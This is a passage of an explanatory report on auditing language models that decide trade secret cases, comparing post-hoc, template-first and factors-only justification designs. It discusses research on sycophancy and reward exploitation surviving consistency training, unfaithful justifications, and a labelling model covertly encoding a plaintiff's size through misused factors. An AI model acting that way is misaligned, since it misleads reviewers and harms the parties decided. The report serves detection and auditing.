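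The effect of the facts alone is harder to explain. A request may look worse next to ones that clearly qualify, or the comparison may help the model detect what the request lacks. Human annotators judged 39 of the requests to be clearly approvable or clearly deniable. The effect was about the same size in both groups, so it was not just a correction of overgenerous decisions.

Another test gave DeepSeek near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Changing the recorded decisions moved approval by only 9 points, compared with 43 for near-copies of the request itself, but the facts still had an effect of 22 points. The recorded decisions may matter less when past cases are less similar, as many retrieved cases would be. Yao and colleagues also chose requests that were difficult for DeepSeek, and they found little effect on other requests.

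An audit for consistency can miss an early mistake that the model keeps repeating. If the log contains one wrong decision against a plaintiff with a nondisclosure agreement, and the model sees it whenever a similar case arises, later decisions may agree with it and keep the contradiction rate low. The reviewer should rerun some cases with the past decisions hidden from the model.

Yao and colleagues had a model decide each past case again before showing it. When a quarter of the stored decisions were deliberately wrong, they estimated that this check removed most of the resulting shift. But the checking models also made mistakes, and on the measure the researchers had planned in advance, which counts those mistakes, the shift fell by 31–50%, short of their 70% goal.

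### Training a model to be consistent

A developer could also train a model to avoid contradictions. Pres and colleagues give a general objective for this. A function φ scores a pair of inputs and outputs as 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and training maximises

ordinary training objective + λ × average of φ

where λ sets how much consistency matters. To apply the result model, φ would be −1 whenever the model finds for a plaintiff but against one with a case at least as strong. Over comparable pairs, the average of φ is then the contradiction rate with a minus sign, so training would directly lower the number that the audit reports. The ordinary objective discourages useless solutions, such as always finding for plaintiffs.

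Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee honesty, and that too much pressure towards consistency could make a model rigid where it should respond to context. Such pressure could also strengthen a fault the model already has. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency methods on open models they had first trained to misbehave. Some models were sycophantic, meaning they agreed with users who were wrong, for example by confirming an incorrect answer to an arithmetic problem.

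| Fault | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow harmful examples | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Relying on accidental patterns in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is a stable habit. Sycophantic answers follow much the same template every time, while attempts to exploit a scoring system vary widely. One method trains a model to answer a question that includes the user's opinion the way it would answer the question alone. If the model is already sycophantic without the opinion, this training makes it more reliably sycophantic.

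Consistency training can help in ordinary models. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that it raised the share of non-sycophantic answers in Gemma 2 2B from 48.9% to between 61.7% and 64.0%, depending on the method. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the model that training starts from. In their experiments with Llama 3.1, consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 percentage points on average in the base versions but had almost no effect in versions already trained to follow instructions.

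These studies did not involve legal decisions, but a similar risk seems likely. A model that gives public disclosure (F27) too little weight in some cases might learn to do so in every case, and the resulting fall in its contradiction rate would look like progress. Developers should check the model's decisions against independent legal judgements before and after such training.

### Consistency without faithfulness, and the reverse

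Suppose a model finds for the plaintiff whenever there is a nondisclosure agreement (F4) and for the defendant otherwise, and its justification always lists every factor that favours the winner. Its decisions agree with both precedents, since the plaintiff in A had an agreement and the plaintiff in B didn't. They are also always consistent with each other under both the result model and the reason model, because any plaintiff with a case at least as strong as an earlier winner's must have an agreement too. But the justification in the new case is unfaithful, because it gives F4, F6 and F15 as reasons when only F4 affected the decision. Deleting Arden's security measures (F6) and unique product (F15) from the file would not change the outcome.

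Suppose a program counts the factors that a case shares with each precedent and copies the outcome of the one that shares more, with ties going to the defendant. The program prints the counts and the precedent it followed, so its explanation is always faithful to how it decided. The variant shares three factors with A and three with B, so Brock, the defendant, wins. If Arden's information could also be reverse-engineered (F16), the case would share four factors with A and three with B, and Arden would win. The printed counts show why the outcome changed, but the change violates the result model because an additional weakness in Arden's case made Arden win.

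### When to depart from a precedent

Courts don't treat consistency as an absolute duty. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) cites the US Supreme Court's description of following precedent as a norm but not "an inexorable command". It explains that when precedents support several possible rules equally well, judges choose between them by considering justice, policy or principle. Philosophers don't agree on why precedents should count at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, it is unclear why the similarity of two situations is a reason to treat them alike. We therefore can't tell from a contradiction in a log alone whether either decision was wrong, or which one.

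Legal systems recognise some specific grounds for departing from precedent. In *When Precedents Clash* (2024), a later court can discard a decision if the court that made it ignored a binding precedent from a higher court. Higher courts can overrule lower ones, and according to the modal logic paper, the UK Supreme Court is not formally bound by its own earlier decisions.

A language model could have similar grounds for departing from an earlier decision. That decision may rest on a mistaken factor, in which case someone should correct the record. The law may have changed since. The new case may also contain an important fact that no factor covers, such as Arden's customers returning their notes. Following a precedent that disclosure to outsiders defeats a claim might then be consistent with the recorded factors but unfair to Arden.

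The model's justification should identify any earlier decision it departs from and give the reason. Auditors can then count announced departures separately from unannounced contradictions. A person should review each departure and decide which decision stands, because a model free to overrule its own precedents could excuse any contradiction. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues recommend removing overturned precedents from the collection. Doing the same in a model's log would also stop overturned decisions from influencing new ones.

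## Three ways to connect a factor justification to a model's decision

Editing case files, probing activations and auditing logs can reveal that a justification doesn't match the model's decision. A developer can also make a mismatch less likely by choosing in advance how to connect the two.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What it secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justify afterwards | A decision, the factors in the case and a stock of precedents | An argument for that decision | A correct comparison with precedents |
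| Template first | The case file and a blank list of factors and issues | A completed template, then an answer | A justification in a form that a reviewer can check |
| Factors only | The case file for a labelling model, then only its labels for a deciding program | A list of factors, then a decision | Causal faithfulness from the factors to the decision |

### Justifying the decision afterwards

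A court or company may use a classifier, a program that sorts cases into outcomes, without being able to see how it works. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma (2022) built a program that generates arguments for a classifier's decisions, in the style of HYPO and CATO. The program takes the decision as given and treats the classifier's training examples as precedents.

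The program generates arguments for both sides, much as in a three-ply argument. The proponent cites a precedent with the same outcome as the decision and as few relevant differences as possible. The proponent can answer the opponent's distinctions by downplaying them or by arguing that another difference makes up for them. Each answer amounts to editing the precedent until it would bind the new case under the result model. The finished argument therefore shows readers what they would have to accept to accept the decision.

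Suppose a classifier finds for Arden in the variant. The program cites precedent A, and the opponent points to the public disclosure (F27). The proponent replies that F27 replaces the reverse-engineerable information (F16) in A. With that substitution, A has the same factors as the variant. To accept the decision, a reader must accept that the plaintiff in A would still have won if it had publicly disclosed its information.

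If the classifier finds for Brock instead, the program cites precedent B and the opponent points to Arden's nondisclosure agreement (F4). F4 is the only difference between the two cases, so nothing can make up for it. The program then gives an empty reply, which is a bare assertion that the difference doesn't matter. The reader must accept that the plaintiff in B would have lost even with an agreement.

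Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent can always win if it has a precedent to cite and the program allows some reply, even an empty one, to every distinction. The program could therefore defend a decision for Brock in the new case, even though A requires a win for Arden. That defence would show that accepting the decision means accepting a contradiction between precedents. A reviewer can criticise the assumptions in a successful defence, but the defence is no evidence that the decision was right.

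The program was tested on three datasets from outside the law. The last column of the table shows how often the real outcome had a precedent with no relevant differences.

| Dataset | Cases | Consistent cases | Equally good precedents, on average | Outcomes with a fully matching precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms: edible or poisonous | 8,124 | 98.8% | 82 | 99.8% |
| Telecom customers: stayed or left | 7,032 | 48.4% | 77 | 91.5% |
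| Master's applicants: admitted or refused | 500 | 79.8% | 106 | 92.0% |

With dozens of equally good precedents, choosing which to cite is somewhat arbitrary, as Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge. A fully matching precedent is also weak evidence that a prediction is correct when the data contain many contradictions. In the customer data, 96.9% of a classifier's correct predictions had such a precedent, as did 93.5% of its wrong ones. The gap was wider for the master's applicants, where the figures were 95.1% and 68.8%.

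The contradictions were more informative, since the best classifier on the customer data scored 0.891 out of 1 on consistent cases and 0.722 on inconsistent ones. A warning that the precedents conflict might therefore help a reader more than a polished argument based on one of them.

Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, changed the program to prefer precedents that the rest of the collection supports. For a given precedent, they count the cases at least as strong for its winner, including the precedent itself. Let a be the number of these with the same outcome, d the number with the opposite outcome and N the size of the whole collection. Their preferred score combines two measures:

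r = a / (a + d)

s = a / N

score = 2rs / (r + s)

Suppose a collection of 100 cases contains five, including A, that are at least as strong for the plaintiff as A, and plaintiffs won four of the five. Then r is 0.8, s is 0.04 and A scores about 0.08. A precedent with the same win rate across more cases would score higher.

They tested this on six datasets. In a sample of US Supreme Court cases, the number of contradictions from the cited precedents fell from 62,600 to 16. In data on reoffending, it fell from 492,176 to zero. The program no longer had to ignore any cases, whereas Prakken and Ratsma had to remove 11% of the customer data to make it consistent. But the conflicting decisions are still in the collection, and a party who loses because of one precedent would want to know about the precedents on the other side.

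Peters and colleagues also built a collection from a classifier's earlier predictions, for use when its training data are private or lost. They trained a classifier on half the customer data, had it predict the outcomes for the other half and added each prediction to the collection. This collection contained fewer contradictions than one with the true outcomes. It also preserved the classifier's mistakes, which they consider an advantage because the justifications then better reflect what the classifier has learnt. But if a legal model kept repeating a mistake, the justification would show only that a decision was typical of the model, not that it was legally correct.

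### When precedents suit the data

Precedents can justify a decision only if the outcomes in the data follow something like the result model. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, examined records of whether 5,873 offenders in the United States reoffended within two years. Only 8% of the cases were consistent. A 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences did not reoffend, while a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences did. Together, these two cases contradicted about 4,000 others.

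The researchers then kept only each person's age and number of earlier offences, and replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of a simple risk rule, which made the data fully consistent. This is encouraging for legal uses, where the precedents are decisions, because a decision about one person can set a precedent for decisions about others in a way that one person's behaviour does not for anyone else's.

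Decisions can also look inconsistent because the records are incomplete. COMPAS is a widely used program that predicts reoffending and recommends levels of supervision. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) found in *A case-based-reasoning analysis of the COMPAS dataset* that its risk scores were highly inconsistent but its supervision recommendations were largely consistent. They argue that the scores appear inconsistent only because the dataset lacks important inputs. A reviewer of trade secret decisions could likewise mistake consistent decisions for inconsistent ones if the list of factors omitted something that legitimately affected the outcomes.

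Some settled law doesn't fit the result model either. Under the Dutch rules on repairing damage, breaking a statute can help show that an act was unlawful. But in the version van Woerkom and colleagues analysed, it defeats the claim if the statute was not meant to prevent that kind of damage. The same fact can therefore help either side, and whichever side a program assigns it to, some correctly decided cases will contradict one another. An expert would have to split the fact into two factors before using it in a justification.

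### Filling in the template first

A developer who controls the model's instructions can ask for the factors before the answer. For the new case, the model would list F4, F6, F10 and F15, name a winner on each issue, cite precedent A and only then find for Arden. Because the template comes first, it can influence the answer, but the model can still read the whole file and may rely on that instead. In the credit card experiments, models given step-by-step instructions for applying a rule sometimes just counted the factors on each side.

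To see how much the template matters, a reviewer can edit it separately from the file. Suppose a model with this design produces the following results. The third and fourth rows use a copy of the file without Arden's security measures (F6).

| F6 in the file | F6 in the template | Decisions for Arden |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Yes | No | 74% |
| No | Yes | 41% |
| No | No | 35% |

Removing F6, the factor for security measures, from both the template and the file lowers Arden's share by 45 percentage points. Removing it only from the template lowers the share by 6 points, and removing it only from the file lowers it by 39. The security measures therefore affect the answer mostly through the file, not the template. The template correctly identifies a cause of the decision, but it is not a record of how the model decided.

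An ordinary program can also check whether the answer follows from the completed template. If the model lists the right factors in the new case and then finds for Brock, the program can report a conflict with A. This check works only when the chosen rule settles the case. In the variant, neither precedent binds, so the program would accept either answer.

The developer could go further and give the completed template, without the file, to a second copy of the model. That copy couldn't reread the evidence, but free text in the template could still give it extra information. For example, an F6 entry that describes "a small family firm that kept its mixing room locked" includes the plaintiff's size as well as its precautions. The developer could prevent this by passing on only the factor codes.

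### Deciding only from the factors

In the factors-only design, a language model labels the file and a separate program decides from the labels. If f turns a file x into a list of factors, and g turns that list into an outcome, then

decision = g(f(x))

If g is deterministic, two files with the same labels always get the same decision. Machine-learning researchers call this system a concept bottleneck model, because the information has to pass through a short list of named concepts.

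In an early example from law, SMILE labeled the factors in a case and IBP used those labels to predict the outcome. Santosh and colleagues credit the two programs with pioneering automatic factor ascription without bypassing legal reasoning. But IBP was much less accurate with SMILE's labels than with human ones, because it couldn't make up for SMILE's labeling errors.

The deciding program could also apply the result model directly. Liu, Lorini and colleagues prove in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (2022) that a set of precedents is consistent exactly when some classifier agrees with all of them and follows the result model for every combination of factors. The classifier can return "undetermined" where the precedents allow either outcome. This equivalence lets researchers analyze precedents with methods for explaining classifiers, such as finding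 a smallest set of facts that guarantees an outcome.

For the new case, that set includes the absence of certain factors as well as Arden's strengths. Precedent A guarantees a win for Arden because F4 and F6 are present and 11 of CATO's 13 defendant factors are absent. The other two, F10 and F16, could be present without removing the guarantee. A justification that cites only the agreement and the security measures omits the required absences, even though adding F27 alone would remove the guarantee.

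Peters and colleagues describe a system by Odekerken and Bex that uses precedents in this way to classify web shops. The system compares a shop's factors with those of earlier shops and labels it fraudulent, honest or neither, leaving the "neither" cases to a person. It shows the user the precedent that determined the label, and a user who disagrees can add factors and correct the label.

### What the restriction costs

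Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, measured how much less accurate an argument program is than an ordinary classifier. As in the credit card experiments, precedents can defeat the program's default outcome. The program gets its yes-or-no features from a decision tree, a learned series of questions such as whether a person is 21 or younger.

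| Dataset | Cases | Decision tree | Argument program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 6,172 | 67.5% | 66.3% |
| Invented welfare applications | 2,000 | 99.6% | 99.5% |

On the reoffending data, the program's network of arguments was also 91% smaller than the decision tree on average, which might make it easier to inspect. The handling of people with identical features but different outcomes affected accuracy more than the choice between the two methods. Giving everyone in such a group the majority outcome produced an average accuracy of 64.1% across the settings tried, compared with 49.1% when the conflicting outcomes stayed in the data.

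The small loss of accuracy is weak evidence about language models, because the decision tree is a simple classifier and also supplied the program's features. In the credit card experiments, which are a closer comparison, letting a program decide was less accurate than GPT-4o's direct answers when cases had few factors, but more accurate when they had many. However, the correct answers in those experiments came from the program's own rule, and GPT-4o is long out of date. Neither experiment shows how a factors-only system would compare with a current model deciding real trade secret cases.

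The deciding program also needs a rule for interpreting missing labels. Santosh and colleagues describe how early legal rule programs faced the problem of distinguishing between failing to prove something and knowing that it is false. If the labelling model misses Arden's nondisclosure agreement, a program that treats every unlabelled factor as absent will decide as though no agreement existed. If the labelling model could answer "unclear", the program could try both possibilities and report whether the outcome changes.

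The precedents may have a similar problem. Santosh and colleagues cite Berman and Hafner's point that a defendant's win on a procedural ground, such as lack of evidence, may not help a later defendant whose case has the same facts. If the plaintiff in B lost for such a reason, B's factors and outcome would be misleading input for the program.

### Information that leaks past the factors

Even when a program receives only factors, their scores can carry other information. Suppose the labelling model gives a probability for each factor instead of a yes or no. Two companies have identical locks and file permissions, but the model scores F6 at 0.95 for the small company and 0.75 for the large one. A reader would conclude that both had security measures. But a classifier trained on decisions that favoured small companies could learn to find for the plaintiff only when the score exceeds 0.85. The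 plaintiff's size would then affect the decision without appearing in the list of factors.

Rounding the scores to yes or no prevents that, but if a developer trains the labelling model and the classifier together to predict outcomes, the labelling model may still learn to pass extra information to the classifier by misusing a factor. For example, restricted materials (F14) might seldom occur in the training cases. If the labelling model assigned F14 to every small plaintiff, it would make more labelling errors, but the classifier could use F14 to identify small plaintiffs. Training could reinforce this if it made the predicted outcomes more accurate.

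Training the labelling model only to match expert labels, and leaving it unchanged while training the classifier, removes this incentive. A reviewer can then test for any remaining leak by changing the plaintiff's size in a file and checking whether the labels or their scores change. The reviewer can also take cases that experts labelled identically and try to predict the plaintiff's size from the model's labels. If the predictions are better than chance, the model's labels contain information that the experts' labels don't.

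A developer might also try to recover lost accuracy by adding a direct route from the file to the decision. The list of factors would then explain only part of the decision, as in the template-first design. Without that route, however, the restriction that keeps out Arden's size also keeps out legitimate facts that no factor covers, such as Arden's customers returning their notes.

### Does a justification need the real causes?

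Peters and colleagues use "justification" to mean an explanation made without access to the model. It presents the assumptions under which a decision can be justified, not the model's actual behaviour. Similarly, an appeal court generally asks whether a judge's stated reasons support the decision in law, not whether they match the judge's private thoughts. Prakken and Ratsma add that access to a model is often impossible or uninformative, and that an argument from precedents still gives people grounds to criticise the model's decision.

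Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining opaque models with separate, simpler ones. As Prakken and Ratsma recount her argument, the explaining model must be worse than the original, since otherwise it could replace the original, and a worse model may lead users to reject correct predictions. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can interpret directly. Prakken and Ratsma reply that their program makes no competing prediction, because it only generates arguments for the decision it receives. This answers the objection about competing predictions, but it also means users can't learn from the program when the decision had a different cause.

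The comparison with judges has limits too. Courts use other safeguards besides written opinions to keep decisions fair. For example, a judge with a financial interest in a party generally has to step aside, even if the opinion would have been sound. One model may also decide thousands of cases, so a hidden preference could affect far more people than one judge's would.

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities used an opaque algorithm to identify possible fraud, and it was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. The authorities told wrongly flagged families to repay their benefits. A program that justified each decision afterwards might have found a respectable precedent for every one. Reading the arguments one at a time would not have revealed that the algorithm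 flagged people with dual nationality more often.

Prajescu and Confalonieri nevertheless consider argument-based explanations the best fit for European law, because people can contest them. The European Union's data protection rules require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Brock could contest an argument that F27 takes the place of F16. But an argument made without access to the model doesn't describe the model's logic, so it probably wouldn't meet that requirement by itself.

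### A decision driven by the plaintiff's size

Suppose a model finds for every small plaintiff and against every large one, but always labels the factors correctly. The table compares its decisions with those of a program that receives only the factors and applies the result model to precedents A and B.

| Case | Biased model | Best defence afterwards | Factors-only program |
|---|---|---|---|
| New case, small Arden | Arden wins | A, with no relevant differences | Arden wins |
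| New case, large Arden | Brock wins | B, with empty replies and a conflict with A | Arden wins |
| Variant, small Arden | Arden wins | A, with F27 in place of F16 | Undetermined |
| Variant, large Arden | Brock wins | B, with an empty reply about F4 | Undetermined |

When Arden is small, the decision in the new case is correct because precedent A requires it. An unbiased judge who followed A would also have ruled against Brock. But a lawyer who read the justification would wrongly expect a large plaintiff with the same factors to win too. When that plaintiff loses, the conflict with A reveals the mistake but not its cause.

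In the variant, the precedents allow either decision, and each has an arguable defence. A reviewer who judges the two justifications on their merits may find nothing wrong with either, even though only Arden's size separates the winning plaintiff from the losing one. The argument for ignoring the real causes of a decision is therefore weakest where precedent leaves a choice, as it probably often does in disputes worth taking to court. Asking the model to complete a template first wouldn't help, because it could list the same correct factors both times and then decide by size.

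A person chooses the variant in the factors-only program. If the developer used IBP instead, Brock would win whether Arden was large or small. Size could still affect the result through the labels. The labelling model might record the trade fair talk as F10 when Arden is small and as F27 when it is large. A small Arden would then win, and the program's trace would not explain why the labels differed. A reviewer could discover the difference by changing Arden's size in the file and comparing the model's labels for the same passage.
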